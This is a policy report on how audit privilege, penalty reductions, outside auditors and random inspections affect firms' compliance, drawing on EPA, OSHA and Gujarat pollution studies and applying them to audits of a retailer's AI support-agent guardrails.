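A firm that searches for its own violations can fix them early, but it also produces evidence that others can use against it. Since the 1990s, American regulators and state legislatures have offered firms several kinds of protection to encourage these searches. These offers have brought in thousands of disclosures, most of them about paperwork. There is much less evidence that the offers brought serious violations to light.

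### Why a firm might prefer not to know

To comply with regulations, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points where emissions might escape at its Texas plants, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. No regulator could do that for every company. But once a company has the results, a court may demand them, an employee may leak them, and loyal staff may have to testify about them. Pfaff and Sanchirico also describe firms that discovered unexpected emissions, voluntarily reported them to the regulator and received large fines, including a well-known case involving Coors in Colorado.

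The retailer with the support agent could face the same dilemma. Suppose its phone app has run without the content filter for a year and nobody at the company has noticed. With the same £500,000 penalty and 2 per cent chance of being caught as before, the expected penalty is £10,000. A review by the retailer's engineers would find the gap, but their written report might raise the chance of a fine to 10 per cent. The expected penalty would then be £50,000, because the retailer could still be fined for the past year even after fixing the app. These figures are invented, but they show how a review can raise a firm's expected penalty, on top of the cost of the review itself.

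*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) proposes making the fine depend on how hard the firm investigated. If the retailer's own review raises its chance of a fine fivefold, the regulator could cut the fine to a fifth, or £100,000. The expected penalty would still be £10,000, so the retailer would lose nothing by investigating. But the regulator would have to estimate how much the review had raised the chance of a fine.

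### Privilege, immunity and reduced penalties

Real laws use simpler rules. Suppose the retailer carries out the review, finds the gap and fixes it. Of the £500,000 penalty, £3,000 is what the retailer saved by not running the filter on the app, and the rest is punishment.

Under an *audit privilege*, the regulator cannot use the retailer's report as evidence, but it can still impose the full penalty if it proves the violation another way, such as from the filter provider's bills. Under an *audit immunity*, the regulator cannot penalise a retailer that disclosed the gap and fixed it, even if the regulator knows everything about the violation. Under a penalty reduction, a retailer that discloses the gap still pays part of the penalty.

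| Rule | Can the regulator use the report? | What the retailer pays |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Yes | £500,000 if caught |
| Audit privilege | No | £500,000 if other evidence proves the violation |
| Audit immunity | Yes, but not to impose a penalty | Nothing |
| Punishment waived | Yes | £3,000 |
| Punishment cut by 75% | Yes | £127,250 |

The two reductions in the table follow EPA's policy, but many states went further. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) counts 26 states that had enacted a privilege or an immunity for environmental audits, including 20 that had both. Eight extended the protection to criminal cases. A privilege typically lapses if the firm doesn't correct the violation diligently, and it doesn't cover information in reports that other laws require.

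### The EPA and OSHA policies

EPA introduced its Audit Policy in 1995. The revised version, EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), divides a civil penalty into the money the firm saved by breaking the rule and a "gravity-based" part, which is the punishment. EPA waives the punishment for a firm that meets all nine of these conditions:

- The firm found the violation through an audit or a system for managing compliance.
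- It was looking voluntarily. A breach that shows up in monitoring the law already requires does not qualify.
- It told EPA in writing within 21 days. The clock starts when any employee has reasonable grounds to think a violation may have occurred.
- It came forward before a regulator was likely to find the violation or an outsider had reported it.
- It corrected the violation, usually within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
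- It agreed to take steps to prevent a repeat.
- The site had no similar violation in the past three years, and the firm had no pattern of them across its sites in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
- The firm cooperated with EPA.

EPA cuts the penalty by 75 per cent for a firm that meets every condition except the first. It also generally won't recommend prosecuting a company that qualifies, though it may still recommend prosecuting individuals. Since 1986, it has not routinely asked for audit reports.

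EPA can still collect whatever the firm saved. Otherwise, a firm could break a rule for years, confess and keep the profit. In the example, the retailer would repay the £3,000, so it would gain nothing over a competitor that had paid for the filter all along.

EPA opposes state privilege and immunity laws. It argues that privilege hides the facts investigators and injured people most need, such as what caused a violation, how much harm it did and how to stop it happening again. It also says immunity prevents states from imposing penalties that fit the seriousness of the violation. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, EPA threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted such laws.

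The federal terms have changed little since 2000, and in June 2026 EPA still listed the same conditions and penalty reductions on its website. The main change was an online system that EPA (2015) launched to settle routine disclosures faster. In *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, D'Angelo and Green (2025) advised companies that the agency now seemed to prefer cooperation and voluntary disclosure to adversarial enforcement. That preference could weaken the disclosure policy it is meant to support, because firms that don't expect a penalty have little reason to seek a reduced one.

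OSHA adopted a policy on voluntary self-audits in July 2000. It will normally not cite an employer that finds a hazard and fixes it before an inspection or an accident, provided the employer has also taken steps to prevent a repeat. OSHA does not routinely ask for self-audits at the start of an inspection, and it treats a prompt response to an audit as a sign of good faith. The employer does not have to report the hazard to OSHA, so the policy may make workplaces safer without bringing any violations to light, and nobody can count how often that happens.

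### What firms disclosed

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used EPA's policy to disclose actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 sites. EPA presented this as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, which contained about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases that EPA had brought through ordinary enforcement.

| | Disclosed by firms | Ordinary enforcement |
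|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount for disclosure | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases, $527,236 in court cases |

One EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations at 314 sites. The telephone company GTE accounted for 511 of the violations because it had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Such disclosures have some value, since a fire crew would want to know about the acid. But EPA apparently counted each battery as a separate violation, which inflated the total.

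Part of the gap comes from the rules. A factory gets no relief for exceeding its discharge limit if it found the violation through monitoring that its permit requires. Ordinary enforcement cases also reflect what EPA's inspectors look for, so they are not a representative sample of all violations. Still, when Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations of the same law, the disclosed ones usually carried lower fines.

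The way EPA reduces fines offers another explanation. Let *x* be the share of the penalty that is punishment, and *p* the chance that EPA would catch the violation anyway. A firm that qualifies for the full waiver pays only the remaining share, 1 − *x*, so it gains by disclosing if

*x* > 1 − *p*.

This is Kaplow and Shavell's condition applied to a discount on only part of the fine. In the retailer's case, punishment makes up 99.4 per cent of the penalty, so disclosure pays if the chance of being caught is above 0.6 per cent. If the retailer had instead saved £150,000 by skipping a more expensive check, and the total penalty were still £500,000, disclosure would pay only if the chance were above 30 per cent.

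Paperwork violations save firms little, so the waiver covers nearly all of the penalty. GTE had saved about $52,000 by not reporting its batteries, and EPA waived $2.38 million in punitive penalties. A factory that put off buying pollution controls would have to repay much more. Pfaff and Sanchirico had too few cases with a breakdown of the fine to test this explanation properly. They also suggest that some firms may disclose small violations to distract EPA from large ones, but they have no direct evidence for this.

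The same pattern appears in other data. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that the authorities had caught. The disclosers were more often large companies, and they were more likely to disclose reporting violations than illegal emissions or permit breaches. The study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led companies to use the policy more, which does not fit well with the theory that firms disclose because they fear being caught.

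Use of the policy has grown a great deal since then. EPA (2021) counted more than 10,000 organisations that disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 sites between 1995 and 2020. More than half of the violations were failures to report under a single law, which requires firms to tell the authorities and the public about hazardous chemicals. The online system seems to have increased disclosures without changing this pattern. By 2018 disclosures had risen by 75 per cent, and over half still involved the same law, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018).

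### What state privilege and immunity laws did to pollution

State laws allow a better test, because legislatures adopted different protections at different times. According to Guerrero and Innes, the economist Sarah Stafford found in 2006 that these laws generally made firms more likely to disclose violations. An earlier Stafford study of compliance with hazardous waste rules recorded only whether a plant had any violation, so a missing form counted the same as a dangerous leak.

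Guerrero and Innes looked at pollution instead. They compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states before and after each state changed its law, using data from 1989 to 2003 and allowing for industry size, state politics and nationwide trends. In one of their main estimates, a privilege reduced emissions by about 16 per cent and immunity raised them by about 12 per cent. Government inspections fell in states that had adopted a privilege and rose in states that had adopted immunity.

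Their explanation is that both protections encourage firms to audit themselves, but immunity also removes most of the reason to prevent violations. A firm with only a privilege still faces a penalty if the regulator finds other evidence. The result gives some support to privilege, despite EPA's objections, and also supports EPA's case against full immunity.

The effects of audit privilege and reduced penalties are hard to separate. Only six states had one protection without the other, so the estimates depend heavily on those six and on differences in timing. The emissions figures also came from the plants' own reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, whose accuracy other researchers have questioned. If a privilege made firms less candid in those reports, reported emissions could fall even if actual pollution did not.

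The evidence for EPA-style penalty reductions is weaker than for audit privilege. The 2008 version of the study linked both to lower pollution, but the abstract of the published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), links only privilege to it.

### Whether disclosers cleaned up

Even a trivial disclosure could be useful if it identified firms that police themselves well, because regulators could then inspect those firms less and spend more time on the others. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) tested this with firms that had disclosed violations to the EPA and committed to self-policing. The firms' compliance and environmental performance improved, and regulators shifted inspections away from them. Toffel and Short conclude that the reduced scrutiny seemed justified.

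In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short reported that disclosers had fewer accidental toxic releases, such as spills and tank failures. They found strong evidence of this among sites with clean records but none among sites with worse ones. This suggests that a regulator that relaxed inspections for every discloser would have been wrong about the sites that most needed watching. The firms also chose to disclose, so some of them may have been about to improve anyway.

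Studies disagree on whether self-audits improve compliance. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance*, found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance at factories in Michigan. Factories with poor records were also less likely to audit themselves. Khanna and Widyawati (2011) found that self-audits improved compliance with air pollution rules at plants owned by large listed companies. The studies covered different rules, kinds of plant and periods, so both could be right.

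What the regulator does after a firm promises to police itself seems to matter. A 2010 study by Short and Toffel of hundreds of industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act found that firms that had committed to self-regulation complied better, but only under certain conditions. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short says the lesson for regulators is that watching firms works better than warning them. Schemes that reward disclosure with fewer inspections may therefore remove the pressure that made the promise credible.

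OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs offer that kind of reward. If OSHA reviews and approves an employer's safety system, it exempts the site from routine inspections, though it still investigates complaints and serious accidents. To qualify, a site also needs a low injury rate, which is calculated from the same employer-kept logs that miss so many injuries. GAO reported in 2004 that OSHA lacked the data to judge fully whether its voluntary programmes worked. In 2009 it found that OSHA's controls could not ensure that only qualified sites took part. The sites' low reported injury rates are therefore poor evidence that they are safer than average, though they may well be.

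### How much protection to give

The best argument for protection is that firms can find violations that no inspector would. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, which EPA cites, more than half of the companies said they would expand their environmental audits in return for lower penalties. These companies stood to gain from saying so, but Stafford's results suggest that protection affects what firms disclose. Protection may also make audits more candid, because an engineer who doesn't expect to see a report in court can write plainly that a manager switched off a filter to save money.

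Keeping an audit report secret does more harm when the report is candid. If the retailer's unfiltered agent helped someone harass a third person, the victim would need a report explaining how it happened, and a privilege might keep them from seeing it. A penalty reduction doesn't have this drawback, because the firm has to tell the regulator what it found. EPA also publishes the agreements it reaches under its policy.

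On balance, the evidence favours reducing penalties for firms that disclose and fix violations, as long as inspections continue. Firms will mostly disclose lapses that are cheap and easy to correct, so the results of such a scheme are a poor guide to how many serious violations remain hidden. Support for audit privilege comes largely from one set of estimates, and support for full immunity is even weaker.

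### Protection for AI test results

American deployers can already keep some test results confidential. A company's lawyers can commission a *red-team* exercise, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, to help them advise the company on its legal risks. The company can then argue that the report is protected as legal advice or as preparation for a lawsuit. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, so a customer who sues could still demand the logs showing that a filter was off.

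Courts also consider why the company wanted the report. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside security firm's report on its 2019 data breach because it found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons even without the prospect of a lawsuit. By that reasoning, a deployer's routine weekly test of its guardrails would probably get no protection. A deployer might respond by sending more of its testing through lawyers and limiting who can read the results, which could keep the results from the engineers who need them to fix the guardrails.

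Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, goes beyond confidentiality by giving a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through methods such as red-team testing. This resembles audit immunity. Unlike EPA's policy, however, the defence does not require the company to have told the state, so a deployer could benefit from finding a violation without disclosing it.

Other proposals would protect people outside the company. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, calls for AI companies to promise not to sue independent researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing systems in good faith. The proposal is aimed mainly at developers, but deployers could make the same promise. That would bring in evidence the deployer had not selected, although outside testers could examine only the routes they could access.

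Confidential reporting to a regulator is a compromise between secrecy and publication. California, for example, exempts its mandatory AI incident reports from public records requests. The regulator can still investigate, but customers can't use the reports to compare companies. Supporters often cite aviation, where pilots send safety reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. But in 2004 GAO found that this system, which began in 1975, still had no formal national programme for evaluating its effectiveness.

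A penalty reduction for AI deployers would probably attract the same kinds of disclosure as EPA's. The retailer would readily report a missing log or a phone app that someone forgot to connect to the filter. It would be much less willing to report that it had removed an expensive check to save money, since it would have to repay the savings. Regulators should also be careful about counting, because a year without a filter on the app could be recorded as one violation or as 100,000 unfiltered requests, just as GTE's oversight with its batteries was counted as hundreds of violations.

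A waiver from the regulator would not stop customers from suing, either. If the unfiltered app had harmed many people, the retailer might fear their claims more than the fine, and disclosing the gap would give those customers evidence. EPA's policy would not help in such a case, because it excludes violations that cause serious harm. That exclusion is fair, but it leaves a deployer with little reason to disclose the failures that outsiders most need to know about.

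## When do outside auditors report truthfully and change what firms do?

Firms rarely volunteer their most serious violations, so regulators and customers often ask for an outside audit. The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by the industrial plants they inspected falsely reported 29 per cent of pollution readings as within the legal limit. When other people chose, paid and checked the auditors, these false reports fell by about 80 per cent and the plants polluted less.

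### How plants bought their audits

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered yearly outside audits of plants that could pollute heavily. An audit team visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and sampled its wastewater and chimney gases. The team sent the results to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

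The court had foreseen that auditors might favour their clients. Audit team members needed degrees in subjects such as engineering and chemistry, and each team had to renew its certificate every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed an inaccurate report and close a plant that failed to file a report.

But the plants still hired and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, and auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors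 cannot have taken all the samples.

Nobody trusted the audit results. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow up on them, but lost.

### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that needed an audit from a private firm. Most were textile factories. The researchers picked 233 plants at random for the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system changed four things:

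- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
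- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

Δ = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged Δ over the water measurements and over the air measurements, then took the average of the two. An auditor whose readings all matched the back-checks would score zero, and one who reported too little pollution would have a negative score. Since positive and negative differences cancel out, an auditor could offset a false low figure for one pollutant with a false high one for another. Anyone who copies the scheme should probably average the size of the errors instead.

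Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system. The auditors there did not know their readings could be checked, so their reports show what auditors did when they expected no check.

### What the back-checks found

False reporting was clearest for dust in plants' boiler gases, which was limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded this limit, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors reported readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit for 73 per cent of plants, while only 19 per cent of the back-check readings fell in that range.

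The back-checks did not show the cluster of results just below the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have shown it if plants were spending only as much on pollution control as they needed to comply, or if a friendly regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could already meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a figure slightly under the limit than to measure a very low one.

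Some of the gap between the two sets of readings may reflect real differences in pollution. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls for the auditor and turn them off afterwards. But that would not explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, or how auditors could afford to take samples at the prices they charged.

Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of back-check readings in the old system met the limit, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent, but did not end false reporting. For dust, auditors in the new system still reported 39 per cent of plants as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

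Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so an influx of more honest auditors does not explain the result. When Duflo and colleagues made the same comparison using only readings that had a back-check, the improvement was somewhat smaller and not statistically significant, but this sample was also much smaller.

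### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

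The average also depends on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They believe the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

More truthful audits did not bring many more plants within the legal limit. The share of readings that met the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because the board rarely threatened or imposed severe penalties on plants slightly over the limit. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases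 where pollution was over ten times the limit.

Each year, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report, and the new system did not clearly change that. Some had good reasons, such as having closed or changed their products, but others risked a penalty. Among plants that filed, the fall in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that especially dirty plants in the old system tended not to file.

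The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They describe these figures as far from definitive.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

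The bonuses for accuracy started a year later than the other changes, which gives some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Nothing similar happened in the old system. This is suggestive, but something else could have changed at the same time.

The bonus alone does not seem large enough to explain the honesty. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than inventing the figures, but the top rate of pay was only 17,500 rupees above the bottom rate. An auditor who faked everything would therefore have been about 8,500 rupees better off per plant. Auditors in the new system were also already more truthful in the first year, when accuracy did not affect their pay. They probably feared losing later assignments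 or their certificates.

Back-checks seem to have mattered too. By the end of the second year, audit firms that had recently been back-checked at one plant in the old system reported more accurately at other plants in that system, apparently because they realised they might be checked there as well.

### Whether the reform lasted

Gujarat adopted part of the new system permanently. The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which they didn't get until 2015. Since then, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence who audits which plant. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. The board was still using random assignment in April 2020, when it postponed that year's audits because of the pandemic, according to Simpliance's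 *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

The board did not continue the back-checks. 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, held them up.

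Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment to find out whether the reduced version works. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), did review audit reports from 26 large plants in Gujarat, including power stations and refineries, for 2017 to 2019. The air pollution figures did not match those from the board's own inspections or from continuous monitors, according to CAG's *Other important issues*. Only six of the reports gave a plant's total air pollution, and five of those totals were wrong. In every case the auditors had measured noise only during the day, although a different limit applies at night. The board had not asked the auditors to explain the missing pollution totals or night-time readings.

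These findings are worrying. The CAG's review shows that nobody was systematically following up obvious gaps in the reports, but it does not show that the reform failed. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest measurements can differ. The experiment covered smaller plants, and the CAG had no comparable figures from before 2015.

Other states studied Gujarat's system without adopting it. Then in August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment and ban auditors from having financial ties to the firms they audit. But they also allow a firm to commission its own audit, and it isn't clear how that fits with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict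 of interest that comes from payment, and leave fees to later guidelines.

| | Old system in Gujarat | Experiment | Gujarat since 2015 | National rules of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | Software, at random | Random assignment, though firms can also commission audits |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The plant, at a fixed rate | Left to guidelines |
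| Who checks the auditor? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings | Officials who read the reports (as of 2019) | An agency that monitors auditors' performance |

The national scheme was slow to start. In late May 2026, the National Productivity Council, which will certify the auditors, was still telling applicants that the forms would be available soon.

### Auditors in factories

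Many companies that buy from factories abroad require suppliers to follow a code of conduct on working conditions, and rely on audit firms to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers, all carried out by one of the world's largest firms in the business. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

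Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look for the same problems as last time and may have become friendly with the factory's managers. Experience also helps auditors spot what a factory is hiding. Managers at audit firms told the researchers that auditors learn, for example, how to tell that a factory uses child labour even when no children are there on the day. But studies of government inspectors suggest that beginners write up every violation, while some veterans let minor ones pass.

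Nobody rechecked the factories, so these results show which auditors report more but not whether their reports are accurate. A supplier that pays for its own audit may have better working conditions, and a factory on its second visit may have fixed what the auditor found on the first. The finding about payment is more convincing because it agrees with the Gujarat experiment, where random assignment rules out most such explanations. Short and colleagues also cite research in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or could sell other services to the firms they audited.

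Auditors can also miss exactly what they are supposed to find. In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Only weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions created by a respected non-profit organisation. According to Short and colleagues, the locked exits and barred windows clearly violated that standard. A manager could have unlocked the exits for the auditors' visit and locked them again afterwards, but bars on windows are much harder to hide, which suggests that the auditors overlooked or excused at least part of the problem.

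A firm can quickly turn on a guardrail before an audit. For example, a retailer that knows when its auditor is coming can turn on its support agent's filter that morning.

### When an outside audit adds information

An audit of a deployer's guardrails is more informative if the deployer did not choose the auditor. Otherwise the retailer could ask several audit firms how they plan to measure coverage, and hire the one that will test the website but not the phone app. A regulator, an insurer or a large business customer could assign the auditor instead. It is harder to decide how often to change auditors. The supply-chain results are a reason to send new people, but a new auditor has to learn how the retailer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

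The deployer can still pay for the audit, as plants in Gujarat do, as long as it cannot change the fee or withhold it after a bad report. The fee also has to cover the work. Suppose an auditor needs two weeks to compare the retailer's logs with its suppliers' bills and read a sample of requests, at a cost of £8,000. If audit firms are selling certificates for £2,000, customers should assume nobody is doing this work. Asking what an audit cost and how many requests the auditor examined is an easy way to spot a worthless one.

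Back-checks might be easier for guardrails than for chimneys. In Gujarat, the second team typically took its measurements ten days after the first, so the two teams measured different smoke. A second auditor of guardrails could examine the same requests as the first, provided the retailer had kept the records. But if the retailer had edited them, both auditors would reach the same wrong answer, so the second should start from another source, such as the model provider's bills. The second auditor should also have no business relationship with the first. The engineering colleges in Gujarat had no reason to please the plants, because the rules did not let them audit plants of that kind. Even so, Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors if the arrangement lasted long enough.

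A truthful report changes little if nobody acts on it. Audits are especially weak where regulators lack the staff to follow up. Mongabay India reports that in March 2025 India's government said almost half of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution control boards were vacant. A former head of one of these boards told the news site that auditors can point out violations, but the authorities still have to act on them. Buyers can also act on audits. After a building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,100 factory workers, many global retailers signed a binding agreement to pay for safety improvements at their suppliers' factories. An AI deployer's business customer could negotiate a contract that lets it pay less or leave if an audit finds that the guardrail checked fewer requests than the deployer promised.

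Someone also has to notice the firms that skip the audit, as many plants in Gujarat did and some employers in New York may have. When the experiment began, the Gujarat board had no definitive list of the plants that needed an audit. Duflo and colleagues started from the board's records of 2,771 small and medium-sized plants that could pollute heavily, and had to collect more details to find out which ones the rule covered. A regulator that wants audits of AI guardrails would first need to know which companies have deployed AI systems that need auditing.

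## When do random and unannounced inspections change compliance?

A regulator can inspect firms at random, target those it suspects, or do both, and it can choose whether to warn them first. In California, firms that the state inspected at random went on to have about 9 per cent fewer injuries. In Gujarat, a regulator that doubled its inspections by adding random ones barely improved compliance. The results probably differ because of which firms inspectors were already visiting and what happened to firms caught breaking the rules.

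Random selection and lack of warning are separate features of an inspection. An inspector can choose a firm at random and then give it a week's notice, or arrive unannounced at a firm that everybody knew was next.

### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs than the comparison group. The uncertainty ranges are wide, at roughly 2 to 16 per cent for injuries and 8 to 40 per cent for costs, so the study gives good evidence of a benefit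 but not of its exact size.

Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where something has just gone wrong. Workplaces with recent accidents have more injuries than others, so comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones would make inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit tends to make them look too effective. Suppose a warehouse that normally has four injuries a year has nine in one year and is then inspected. It will probably have about four the next year whatever the inspector does, but the inspection will seem to have prevented five. If inspections are assigned at random, inspected and uninspected workplaces should differ only by chance, apart from the effect of the inspection itself.

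Better record-keeping could also have distorted the results, since inspectors often tell employers to keep fuller injury logs. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress, under the same title, that the study avoided this problem by counting workers' compensation claims, because an inspection doesn't change an employer's incentives to record those. Many injuries never lead to a claim, but that would bias the comparison only if an inspection changed the share that did.

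The researchers also looked for harm to the businesses. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found no significant effect on employment, payroll, sales or credit ratings, though the sales estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 per cent to a rise of nearly 9 per cent.

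The fall in injuries seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period the study covered. Levine estimated that one inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000. Most of the savings came from indirect costs such as lost production, and the estimate of those costs comes from an insurer's survey of business executives.

CLEAR, a US Labor Department service that grades research, rated the evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know which firms had been in Cal/OSHA's draw, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors could also skip some randomly selected firms, and a few of those may have ended up in the comparison group. But injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the difference.

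The study could not measure whether the threat of an inspection made other workplaces safer. If the comparison firms took more care because they might be inspected next, the 9.4 per cent figure understates the benefit of inspections.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who ran the auditor experiment in Gujarat, ran a second trial with the same pollution board. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes how they doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of 960 plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were getting extra visits, so they could not treat those plants differently.

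Plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more often than plants without them. Average pollution at the end of the study was almost the same in both groups, according to the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”*.

The likely reason is that the board's inspectors were already concentrating on the worst polluters. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits therefore found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose, and the board seldom imposed severe penalties on other plants. Using simulations from an economic model fitted to the trial, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They present the poor targeting of random visits as a hypothesis.

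Inspections also achieve little if the regulator doesn't act on the findings. In the comparison group, the board took no further action at about 83 per cent of the points where it could have. In one case described in the supplement, a plant did nothing after an inspection in September 2008, but installed pollution-control equipment 16 days after the board ordered it to close in January 2009. The board was still not satisfied and ordered another closure in May. The plant changed its production process eight days later, and the board let it reopen in June.

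This is only one plant, but it responded to closure orders and not to inspections. Shortly before the final survey, some plants in the trial also received a letter reminding them of the pollution limits. The letter had no significant effect, much like the announcement of more audits in the Norwegian experiment.

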